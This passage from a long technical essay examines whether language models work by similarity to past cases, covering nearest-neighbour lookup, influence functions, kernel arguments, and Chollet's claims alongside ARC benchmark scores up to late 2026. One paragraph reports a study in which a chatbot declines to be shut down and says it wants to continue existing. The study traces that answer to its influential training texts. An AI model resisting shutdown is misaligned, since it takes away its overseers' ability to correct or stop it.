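4. Give each of these neighbours the weight $e^{-d}$, where d is its squared distance from the new vector. Rescale the weights to add up to 1, and add up the weights of neighbours with the same next word. The result is a probability distribution, $p_{\text{kNN}}$.
5. Mix it with the transformer's own prediction:

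$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)$$

Step 4 applies the taxi smoother, with a Gaussian kernel, to words instead of fares. The best λ in the main test was 0.25.

One test passage describes an early New Zealand rugby team and breaks off at "Having made a significant impact on the". The transformer alone gave the correct next word, "development", a probability of 0.124. The closest stored context was about the same team's captain and his "lasting impact on the", also followed by "development", and it received practically all the weight. So $p_{\text{kNN}}$ was 0.998, and mixing the two predictions gives 0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124, or about 0.34. Another stored context shared a longer string with the test passage, "a significant impact on the", so a program that counts shared words would have ranked it higher. But it concerned a series of games,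 and it received less than a millionth of the weight.

Researchers usually score language models by perplexity. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 16 equally likely words. On Wikipedia text, the lookup reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Khandelwal and colleagues also tried other ways of reusing the training text. On their validation data, the lookup lowered perplexity by 1.9, mixing in word-sequence counts lowered it by 0.2, and mixing in a second transformer that had memorised the whole training text lowered it by 0.1. All three methods used the same text, so most of the gain depends on how the program compares contexts.

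The program compares contexts by a measure that the transformer learned, so its success can't show that language models are nothing more than lookup.

The measure also worked on text the model had not been trained on. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and gave it 3 billion tokens to look up. It reached a perplexity of 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion. Lookup was less effective than training when the subject matter changed. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on novels and other books. Lookup in a store of books lowered this to 20.47, but a model trained on books reached 11.89 without lookup.

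### Why the lookup helps, and where it doesn't

Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, tested on a similar model whether the lookup helps because the stored cases contain information that the transformer has lost. Their store held about 150 million vectors and took up 300 gigabytes. They replaced it with a small trainable table that, like a transformer's ordinary output layer, holds one vector for each of the 33,000 entries in the vocabulary. The table's input was the vector from *before* the last feed-forward layer, whereas the output layer uses the one from after it.

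| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Transformer alone | 21.75 |
| With the small table | 20.35 |
| With lookup in 150 million stored contexts | 19.10 |

The table recovers about 55% of the gain without retrieving any stored cases, so more than half of the benefit comes from combining two of the network's internal representations of the same context. The stored cases still contribute, because perplexity fell almost steadily as Xu and colleagues enlarged the store. The rest of the gain, however, is only about 6% of the transformer's perplexity.

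Xu and colleagues also found that an approximate search, which sometimes misses the true nearest neighbours, gave better predictions than an exact one (19.17 against 19.74, where lower is better). This suggests that closeness is not all that matters. They suspect that the approximation keeps the lookup from relying too heavily on the particular text in its store.

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested whether better next-word prediction also improves question answering. They added lookup to three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using one store of mostly Wikipedia and news text and one of mathematics textbooks. Perplexity fell whenever the store suited the test text. With lookup, the models did slightly better on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, but mostly slightly worse on reasoning tasks. For instance, Llama-2-7B solved 14.8%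 of a set of school mathematics problems on its own, 13.5% with the textbook store and 12.1% with the Wikipedia and news store. Many of the differences are below one percentage point, so it is safer to conclude that lookup did not help with reasoning than that it did harm.

Their examples show why. One question lists three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets and asks how many instruments there are. The model alone correctly answered 11. With lookup it answered 10, because its neighbours included a passage about a delivery route with a completion time of 10. The vectors were close because a number had to come next in both passages, but the delivery time is irrelevant to the number of instruments. For a question about the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the lookup found "Supermarket giant" followed by "Asda", but the answer is Tesco.

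This counts against the idea that the model answers by comparing its late vectors with similar stored ones. The lookup used the same vector that the model's last layers work from, but those layers led to 11 while the neighbours led to 10. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the stores were not the models' own training data, and a far larger store might contain closer cases.

Geng and colleagues also made sure that the right answer was among the neighbours. These are the scores of Llama-3-8B:

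| Questions | Model alone | Right answer among the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 55.8 | 95.6 |
| Natural Questions (facts from Wikipedia) | 23.6 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA (combining two or more facts) | 25.1 | 49.9 |

They take the remaining errors as evidence of a limit on what such models can do by reasoning. Some of these errors may have a simpler cause, the low weight given to the neighbours. In their main experiments, this weight, λ, was at most 0.3. If the same maximum applied here, a wrong word to which the transformer gave a probability above 43% could have been the top prediction even if every neighbour agreed on the right one.

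In the rugby example, whoever wrote the sentence about the captain deserves some of the credit. Khandelwal and colleagues found that lookup helps most with rare facts, names and near-duplicates of training sentences, which can be traced to a particular source. No stored sentence accounts for the count in the instrument question, so the model must have got it some other way.

### Similarity measured by what training changes

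Influence functions don't look for resemblance at all. They estimate how a model's output would change if a given text were added to its training data. The method comes from statistics in the 1970s, and its derivation is short:

1. Training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss over N texts, so the gradient of the average loss is zero there.
2. Add a text z, counted with a small weight ε. This contributes $\varepsilon\nabla L(z)$ to the gradient.
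3. Moving the weights by Δθ changes the gradient of the original average loss by HΔθ, where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives.
4. At the new minimum the two changes must cancel, so $\Delta\theta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$.
5. Any quantity f that depends on the weights, such as the log-probability of an answer, then changes by

$$\Delta f\approx-\varepsilon\,\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

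Adding one ordinary copy of the text corresponds to ε = 1/N.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts a fare of wx for a ride of x km. It has learned w = 3 from 1,000 receipts, and the average squared distance of those rides is 20, which is also the value of H. We then add a receipt of 40 euros for 10 km, for which the model predicts 30. The gradient of the loss is the error times the distance, −10 × 10 = −100, so w rises by 100/(20 × 1,000) = 0.005. The prediction for a 20 km ride rises by 0.10 euros and that for a 2 km ride by 0.01. Refitting the model exactly would raise the 20 km prediction by 0.0995 euros, so the estimate is good.

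Without H, the formula would be the training step that defined the tangent kernel, an error signal multiplied by the dot product of two gradients. Influence is therefore a learned similarity computed at the final weights, whereas the path kernel sums similarity over the whole of training. H corrects for how strongly the rest of the training data constrain the weights.

Influence scores predict how a model's answer would change if the training data changed, and researchers can in principle check these predictions by retraining the model. As with the path kernel, nobody can use the scores to predict the answer itself in advance.

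Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation practical for models with up to 52 billion weights. They approximated H, which is far too large to store, and counted only the weights in the feed-forward layers. They also could not assume that training had reached a minimum, so they estimated the effect of a text while holding the model near its trained state. They expect the method to miss important events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits, which makes it a poor tool for studying something like an induction head.

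In one test by Grosse and colleagues, a chatbot declines to be shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages included one on Anglican churches in the American colonies and one on a coalition government, which share little with the chatbot's answer except words like "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passages included a scene with a lonely spaceship computer named Hal and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues see a common theme of wanting to go on living, and they found the same shift towards abstract links in many other tests. The loss of word overlap is clear, but the likeness between the man in the desert and the chatbot takes some interpretation, and a reader looking for themes might find them too easily.

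Surface similarity therefore predicts the smaller model's outputs better than the larger model's, at least by this method. Model size made less difference for simple facts. When the models completed "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index", the influential passages for both models mentioned inflation and the index.

Grosse and colleagues also found that a training passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the completion, which a thematic measure would not predict. So a passage that names the Consumer Price Index first and inflation afterwards should have almost no influence on how a model completes the inflation prompt. A person who reads that the index measures inflation can use the fact in either direction. This is evidence that these models are limited in how far they generalize from a passage,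 and that they are structured differently from a store of facts that one can search from either end.

Influence on a typical answer was also spread across a great many texts, each with a tiny share. An influence of 1 means that adding a copy of the text to the training data would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, making it about 2.7 times as likely. In eight tests on the largest model, no text reached that level, and the answers contained far more information than one text could supply. On a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question.

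### Documents behind facts and documents behind methods

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones. They asked each of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, 40 questions of each kind. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. For each answer, they used influence functions to rank 5 million documents from the training data by their influence on it.

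They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer itself.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

For the mathematical questions, they also counted an answer as found if separate documents contained its steps. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents in the training sample that contained steps of the answer but did not rank in the top 500.

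The influential documents for the mathematical questions contained methods for solving them. For the slope questions, they included a JavaScript function that computes $(y_2-y_1)/(x_2-x_1)$ and an exam question on the same formula. Documents of this kind were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Text from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, was ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the training data overall.

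Ruis and colleagues also checked whether the same documents matter for different questions by correlating the influence scores of all 5 million documents between every pair of questions. Two questions that need the same procedure with different numbers tended to have similar scores, while two factual questions mostly did not. To test whether this came from the similar wording of the mathematical questions, they repeated the experiment with questions that looked alike but required no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. Some of the original correlation still seemed to come from the way the models laid out their steps.

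They conclude that the models' approach to reasoning is unlike retrieval. This is right about retrieving *answers*, but someone who holds that models answer from similar cases can still say that the relevant cases are those that use the same procedure. Cases that are similar in this sense can have entirely different numbers, so this reply weakens the deflationary conclusion about how far the models' competence extends. It also changes who gets credit, since whoever wrote the JavaScript function deserves some for the method but none for the particular slope that the model worked out. The results are weaker evidence about structure, because they concern what shaped the weights, not what the weights do when the model answers a question.

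The models also already scored at least 80% on these tasks, so the results may not hold at the edge of a model's ability. The 5 million documents are only a sample of the training data, and the mathematical answers may depend on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for sums with small numbers, and the control questions support that view, but they describe their results as evidence, not proof.

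Influence functions may not work at all at this scale. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested them on several tasks and found that the functions performed poorly in most settings. They blame the approximation of H, uncertainty about whether training has converged, and the definition of influence itself, because a change in the weights doesn't always come with a change in behaviour. The last problem would remain even if the calculations were exact.

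Ruis and colleagues had tested the method themselves by removing the most influential examples from the data used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model and retraining it. Accuracy dropped significantly more than when they removed the same number of examples at random. This supports the method for fine-tuning, but the claims about facts and procedures concern pretraining, where the test is hard to repeat.

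Experiments that directly change the training data avoid this problem. In *procedural pretraining*, researchers train a model first on sequences generated by explicit algorithms, which contain no facts about the world, then on ordinary text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that this improves what models later learn from language, code and mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of procedural data improve particular algorithmic abilities, and looks for the internal structures responsible. Such data can't help by supplying answers to questions about the world, so the gain shows that models can carry over something more general than wording or subject matter. It doesn't show how a finished model gets any particular answer.

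### Rare tasks and improbable answers

How often a kind of text occurs in training could matter as much as how similar it is. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) derives predictions about this from the fact that language models learn to predict the next word of internet text. It predicts that a model will be sensitive to the probability of the answer it has to produce, even if the task has a single correct answer and probability should be irrelevant. It also predicts that the probability of the input will matter, but less.

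Forming an acronym is such a task. The first letters of "Coastal Heritage Information Office" spell CHIO, however rare that string may be. Suppose a model combines the evidence it extracts from the four words with how common each string is in text. The evidence from the words favours CHIO over CHIP by 50 to 1, but CHIP is 200 times as common. Multiplying the two gives odds of 4 to 1 for CHIP, the wrong answer. If the model extracted the letters more reliably, so that they favoured CHIO by 5,000 to 1, the odds would be 25 to 1 for CHIO.

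This sketch predicts errors when the correct answer is improbable, even if acronyms are a very familiar task. The mistake does not come from an inability to read first letters or from looking up a similar case. A nearest-case account instead predicts errors when the four words are unlike anything in training. A tester can tell the two accounts apart by keeping the task fixed and varying only how common the correct answer is.

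Ruis and colleagues describe a line of research, mostly from 2022 to 2024, that found models reason better about problems that resemble frequent ones in the training data. They don't claim that their own results overturn this finding. The pattern could arise because models store answers, but also because they have had more chances to learn the methods they have seen more often. If a model stores answers, its accuracy on a sum should depend on how often that sum occurred in training. If it has learned the method, its accuracy should depend on how often the method occurred and be much the same for common and rare numbers. Showing only that accuracy rises with the frequency of "similar problems" therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

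## How arguments shift between fixed and learned similarity

Critics of language models often rely, openly or not, on a short argument:

1. Language models work by similarity to past cases.
2. Systems that work by similarity to past cases are shallow.
3. So language models are shallow.

The conclusion follows only if "similarity" means the same thing in both premises. Often it doesn't, and then the argument is an equivocation.

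### Leap years under three measures

Suppose a program decides whether a year is a leap year by copying the answer for the most similar stored year. It has stored 1896 and 1904, which were leap years, and 1800 and 2001, which weren't. (Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a year ending in 00 must be divisible by 400.) We ask it about 1900, which wasn't a leap year, and 2000, which was.

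| Two years are similar if | Answer for 1900 | Answer for 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| They are few years apart | Leap year (wrong) | Not a leap year (wrong) |
| They leave the same remainders after division by 4 and by 100 | Not a leap year (right) | Not a leap year (wrong) |
| They are both leap years or both not | Not a leap year (right) | Leap year (right) |

Premise 2 is fair for the first measure. A program that uses distance in years contains none of the calendar rule, and it will make mistakes throughout the calendar. But premise 1 is doubtful for such a measure, because fixed measures such as shared wording only partly predict the outputs of real language models.

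The second measure represents a learned one. Premise 1 is plausible for this measure, since attention compares learned vectors and a trained network can be described as comparing inputs by learned features. But Premise 2 now needs its own argument, because the program that compares remainders has most of the calendar rule and lacks only the exception for years divisible by 400, a gap that "shallow" describes poorly.

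The third measure defines similarity by outputs. Premise 1 is then trivially true of anything that answers correctly, including an astronomer, so it can't support a conclusion about shallowness.

This suggests a test for any claim that a system only compares cases. The test is to name the kernel and then ask which performance the claim rules out. The claim that the system goes by distance in years rules out a correct answer for 1900. The claim that it compares these two remainders allows that answer but rules out a correct one for 2000. The claim that it compares years in some way rules out neither answer, because it doesn't name a kernel.

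Some deflationary claims pass this test. Yetman describes a 2019 study by McCoy and colleagues of the language model BERT, which had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found that it often went by word overlap, accepting a conclusion if all its words occurred in the premise. By that measure, "The lawyer thanked the judge" follows from "The judge thanked the lawyer". They had named a simple measure and the failures it implied, and BERT did fail when they tested it on sentences where word overlap gives the wrong answer. Yetman adds that BERT did well on other common test sets where word overlap happens to give the right answer, so the result deflates the claim that BERT understands language much more than the claim that it does well on those sets.

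### Domingos and the "particular kernel"

Domingos defines his similarity measure more exactly than anyone else in this dispute, and he is also the most openly deflationary. In his theorem, the path kernel compares two inputs by how similarly the model's output at each varied during training. He remarks that a kernel machine "simply memorizes the data", and he is blunter in his lecture slides, *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*. There he contrasts the claim that networks discover new representations with his own view that "They're just kernel machines with a particular kernel". The word "just" makes his claim deflationary, but whether it is justified depends on the particular kernel.

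Domingos's argument about reach shows the shift most clearly. Deep networks can get much worse as an input moves away from the nearest training example, and he says this is expected of kernel estimators in high-dimensional spaces. That is true of a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, where nearly every stored case is far from a new one. But a few paragraphs later he says that path kernels "combat the curse of dimensionality", because inputs far apart in the raw input space can be close in the space the path kernel uses. So he explains the networks' weakness by a property of fixed kernels, then explains their strength by saying that path kernels lack it.

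The two remarks can be reconciled if inputs far from the training data in the ordinary sense are usually also far from it in the path kernel's space. That may be true of many networks, but the theorem doesn't show this, so someone would have to measure it.

Domingos's argument also requires deflation in the structural sense, because he doubts that networks discover representations. In his view, the features are gradients of a predefined function, and gradient descent only selects among them. The architecture is fixed in advance, but the gradients also depend on the weights, which training changes. In the three-weight network, training from small initial weights shifted the kernel from depending more on the irrelevant input to depending more on the relevant one. Calling these features "predefined" therefore obscures the fact that the kernel is learned.

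His main aim is to make networks easier to interpret, not to deflate them, and most of the paper's claims don't depend on the word "simply". He thinks the result lets researchers use the knowledge built into network architectures in kernel machines. He leaves open how far the approximation holds when training steps are large.

### Approximate retrieval

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting what followed the last few words in its training text. He also calls them "giant non-veridical memories", meaning that they don't faithfully reproduce what went into them. He likens them to what psychologists call System 1, which is fast and automatic thinking, and sees nothing in how they are trained or used to suggest that they can do the principled reasoning of System 2, which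 is slow and deliberate. Yetman takes the phrase "approximate retrieval" from him.

A literal n-gram model uses a fixed measure of similarity, the exact match of a string of words. If language models worked this way, premise 2 would hold and their reach would be very limited. But when Nguyen compared a rule of this sort with two small transformers, the rule's most probable word often differed from theirs. People who add "on steroids" presumably accept that the literal description is false, but the phrase doesn't specify what replaces exact matching.

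Kambhampati's position requires two deflationary claims, one about structure (models do no principled reasoning) and one about reach (they can't reliably plan for unfamiliar problems). Researchers could test the second without any theory of retrieval. The retrieval account would add something if it predicted *which* planning problems models fail to solve. If similarity depends on wording, giving the objects and actions in a familiar puzzle meaningless names should ruin a model's performance, even though the puzzle's logic is unchanged. If similarity depends on the problem's logic, the new names should do little harm, but then it is harder to see why this kind of retrieval excludes reasoning.

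### Fuzzy hash tables and Yetman's reply

A hash table stores data so that a program can find an entry directly from its label. Walid Saba, an AI researcher whom Yetman discusses, compares language models to *fuzzy* hash tables, which put inputs with shared features into the same bucket and give them similar outputs. This comparison avoids a weakness of the older one with look-up tables. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, but a fuzzy hash table assigns every input to a bucket.

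This account depends on what counts as a "shared feature". If the features are pairs of adjacent letters, as in the translator that turned "kitty" into *chaton*, we can predict the failures, and the account considerably deflates the model's competence. But Yetman notes that such buckets are usually regions of a feature space rather than lists of exact features. If that space is learned, we can't use the account to predict failures until someone examines the space.

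He replies to Saba that the buckets are themselves plausibly learned representations. For example, a system that judges grammar might sort sentences by how well they match stored syntactic patterns. So the fuzzy hash table is one way for a system to use representations.

This counts against the structural deflation, which holds only if the system contains nothing but stored pairs, but it doesn't rule out the other two senses. A table whose buckets represent syntactic patterns could still fail on every construction that was rare in training, and the people who wrote the training sentences could still deserve most of the credit. Yetman also doesn't say which features a language model's buckets use. He therefore concludes only that models sometimes look up memorised answers but don't *always* do so.

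Yetman finds a similar ambiguity in Bender and colleagues' description of a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words it has seen, according to probabilities. This could mean only that models produce text by combining tokens according to their statistics, which describes the task and is true of any language model, however it works. It could also mean that models draw their outputs at random from a learned table, which is a claim about the algorithm and might be false. Readers may accept the description because the first meaning is obviously true, and come away believing the second.

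### The library catalogue

Alison Gopnik compares a language model to a library catalogue, which Shalizi finds the most promising way of thinking about these models. The comparison mainly requires denying the model credit for the knowledge, which belongs to the people who wrote the books and which the catalogue lets others access. Since a very good catalogue is still a catalogue, the comparison can allow that finding the right passage takes a sophisticated measure of closeness.

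Shalizi knows that the similarity measure is unstated. His list of problems with the plain version of the idea includes what "similar" means for contexts in practice, and he answers only with the words "embedding" and "attention", which point to a learned measure. He finds the success of adding nearest-neighbour lookup to a language model very suggestive, but he also cites the follow-up by Xu and colleagues, who got more than half of that gain without any stored cases. He says that a more constructive person would work out how far the library analogy can be pushed and where it breaks down.

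One of Shalizi's proposed experiments would partly do this, because it specifies a kernel. He would like someone to give a Lempel-Ziv compression program as much memory as a large language model has for its weights, feed it the same training text and put it inside a chatbot. Lempel-Ziv compression, which programs such as gzip are based on, reads through a text and builds a dictionary of strings, each the shortest one not yet in the dictionary. It divides "abababa" into "a", "b", "ab" and "aba". A compressor can also act as a language model. If adding a certain letter to the text would lengthen the compressed file by 1 bit, the compressor in effect gives that letter a probability of 1/2, and if it would add 10 bits, about 1/1,000. Past text affects the prediction only where it repeats exactly, so the measure of similarity is fixed.

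Shalizi expects a chatbot built on Lempel-Ziv to have perplexity comparable to a language model's, because Lempel-Ziv provably approaches the best possible compression for a very wide class of sources as the text gets longer. He isn't sure that even the whole web is long enough, and he is more interested in how the chatbot would do in other respects. If exact repetition were enough to do what language models do, a deflationary account with a fixed kernel would be strongly supported. If the chatbot were far worse at answering questions, the difference would have to come from something other than the amount of stored text. The closest experiment he has seen used ordinary gzip, which has far less memory than a language model.

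The experiment also bears on the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. Yetman replies that compression is a plausible way for a model to form representations, since the best predictor of some data is also its best compressor. But the Lempel-Ziv program also compresses data, using only a dictionary of strings. Like "similarity", "compression" covers both simple and sophisticated systems, so calling ChatGPT a compressor does little to support either Chiang or his critics.

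### From abstract features to understanding

Defenders of language models can make the opposite shift. They show that a model has abstract features, as many systems do, and conclude that it understands, which requires more. The vocabulary of machine learning makes this easy. Yetman cites the philosopher William Ramsey, who complains that researchers call practically anything between a network's input and output a representation. By that standard, the claim that a model has representations is as empty as the claim that it compares cases by some measure. Yetman's four conditions are meant to prevent this, and he takes no position on whether models that meet them have beliefs, knowledge or understanding.

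Even identifying a feature is difficult. Yetman reports that Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes (small programs that read one property off a network's internal values) on an openly available language model with about 30 billion weights, to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were right between 72% and 97% of the time on the original statements, but their accuracy dropped sharply on negated versions, in some cases below chance. This would happen if the probes had found a feature that recorded only whether the things named in a sentence go together. Such a feature would be the same for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so a probe reading it would get one of them wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found something that only correlates with truth in the training examples.

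Another argument starts from the observation that different models develop similar internal representations, and takes this as a sign that they are converging on a common picture of reality. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether the similarity extends to reasoning. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 models and measured centered kernel alignment, which is

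$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The rows of X and Y are two models' internal vectors for the same problems, with each column's average subtracted. ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The measure is 1 if the similarities between problems are the same for both models, up to an overall scale.

The alignment was 0.875 in the layers before the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the layers after it. Models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), though the reverse was true in mathematics. Untrained models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so much of the likeness must come from the architecture. A shared measure of similarity is therefore weak evidence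 of shared understanding. The two three-weight networks described earlier are another example. Their tangent kernels have an alignment of 0.95 over the four possible inputs, yet kernel machines using those kernels predicted 1/3 and 0 for the same new case.

Another of Usama and Chang's findings is less convincing. A probe trained on one model could predict whether another model's answers were correct, and removing the directions it relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of predictions. They conclude that the models encode correctness without using it. But the probe was right 66% of the time, against 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. It captured very little information about correctness, so removing those directions was unlikely to change many predictions.

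A third version of the shift is to infer that a model uses rules because a fixed-kernel account fails. In an experiment that Yetman describes, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same, it scored 36%. When they shuffled the names at random, it scored 13%. These results are good evidence that the model wasn't relying on memorised pairs of codes and names, but they aren't evidence of a rule for naming colours, because a model could also produce them by comparing distances and directions in a learned colour space.

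Yetman thinks that no behaviour, however flexible, is enough on its own to show how it was produced. He imagines Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never driven. If she succeeds, she may have a map, but she may also have tried every street, or followed a habit of always turning right that happens to lead to the school.

Shalizi recommends a test by Vafa and colleagues in which researchers specify in advance which cases a model should treat as equivalent. For the source of 0s and 1s whose 1s come in blocks of even length, "011" and "01111" lead to the same state, so a model that has learned the source's structure should make the same predictions after both. After "01" the next symbol has to be a 1, so the model should treat that sequence differently. Shalizi says many other tests can at best show that a model has learned something correlated with the right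 structure.

### Chollet's claim about reach

A more moderate critic can accept that the features are abstract and say that they work only near the training data. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, makes the best-known claim of this kind. In terms of similarity, one can put the argument like this:

1. Training shapes the measure so that cases needing the same treatment *in the training data* end up close together.
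2. It exerts no such pressure on cases governed by a rule that never occurred there.
3. Where those cases end up is therefore largely a matter of luck.
4. More training data moves the boundary outwards but doesn't remove it.
5. People can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, so they have an ability that this method doesn't supply.

This version uses a learned measure in both premises, so it doesn't equivocate. Its third step is the weak one. The kernel machine that learned addition modulo 61 correctly added pairs it had never seen, and a language model completed ABA patterns made of random tokens. In both cases, training had produced something that worked on new inputs. But those inputs followed rules that had many examples in training, so Chollet can reply that they were near the training data in the sense that matters.

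That reply shows that the claim needs a measure of "near" that is independent of the model. If "near" means near by the model's own measure, anything the model handles will count as near, and no success could disprove the claim. Chollet avoids this by supplying the hard cases himself. Each ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver must produce the output for a new input grid. Every task has its own rule, and ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, keeps some tasks private.

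In a 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet why the best language model shouldn't "saturate" ARC within a year. According to *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a forum post about the interview, Chollet called the question empirical but doubted that scaling language models alone would solve ARC, because such methods had reached a plateau. He repeated this diagnosis in the abstract of a talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, writing that "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization" (Chollet, 2025). He also called for tests of how well systems infer rules, explore unfamiliar environments and acquire new skills efficiently.

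### ARC scores from 2025 to late 2026

At first the scores supported Chollet's position. ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that in tests the following month, o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort and no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 0.43% for one leading model and 0.18% for the other.

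| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | At most 3% | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | 0.43% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | – | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | – | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| November 2026 | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

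The last three rows come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists a single ARC-AGI-3 figure for each model. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard harness, so the comparable gain is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

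The difference between Astra's two scores also concerns competence and performance. The model's weights are the same in both harnesses, and so is whatever similarity measure it learned in training. The points it lost on the standard harness can't be due to the games being too far from its training data, since it earned those points when it could keep its own reasoning.

In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, still read the evidence Chollet's way. It described the reasoning of leading models as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage" and warned of new forms of benchmark contamination, presumably meaning that models may do well on hidden puzzles because they have absorbed so much about similar ones. On this reading, high scores on ARC-AGI-2 show that models' knowledge now covers these tasks, but their reasoning is still limited to what that knowledge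 covers.

The smaller models in the table fit this reading quite well. Inkling 2 Small solves four-fifths of ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same kind of grid puzzle as the first ARC test, but almost none of ARC-AGI-3, whose interactive format is several years newer. These results could also mean that small models have trouble keeping track of a long game. At low reasoning effort, Astra's score rose from 17.5% on the standard harness to 98.0% with the adapter.

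Models' low initial scores on each new version of the benchmark are weaker evidence than they look. ARC Prize says its benchmarks have to advance as AI advances, so it has every reason to design each version around what current models can't do. Such a test will show a limit just beyond current models' abilities, whether that limit is a permanent feature of learned similarity or only reflects the present state of the technology.

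ARC Prize changed its reading after Astra. It now speaks of "meaningful progress towards generalization" and says that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. In its notes for one game, Astra recorded which screen position lengthened which part of a mechanism, and it planned its moves in a shorthand it had made up. On the standard harness, those notes are what the model carries from one turn to the next, so its play depends on them. ARC Prize had also expected AI systems to need more actions than people even when they won, and it reports that this hypothesis failed. With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, also singled out how efficiently Astra learns.

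The foundation still says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop says the evidence for that is lacking, and the foundation notes that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and goals, unlike most of the world. But the claim at issue here is narrower than a claim of AGI. By Chollet's chosen measure, leading systems now succeed on new tasks where he doubted that scaled-up language models would. Defending the claim about reach would require showing that the private games resemble something in the training data. Outsiders can't easily check this because, as Shalizi complains, developers describe their training data very badly.

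### Whether search at answer time changes the claim

Chollet can also reply that he doubted language models *alone*, and today's systems do more than run a trained network once. They can work through long chains of reasoning, try out ideas and correct themselves before they answer. If their successes come from this search, he may have been right about pretraining.

Search could find a rule that the training data doesn't contain. Suppose a puzzle's rule combines three steps, each taken from 20 familiar operations such as "mirror the grid" or "recolour the largest shape". The right combination, one of 20³ = 8,000, may not appear in the training data, but a program can still test each combination on the worked examples and keep one that fits. If a learned measure ranks the right operation among its top three at every step, the program has to test only 27 combinations. If it ranks a right operation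 tenth at one step, the program has to consider ten operations at each step, or 1,000 combinations.

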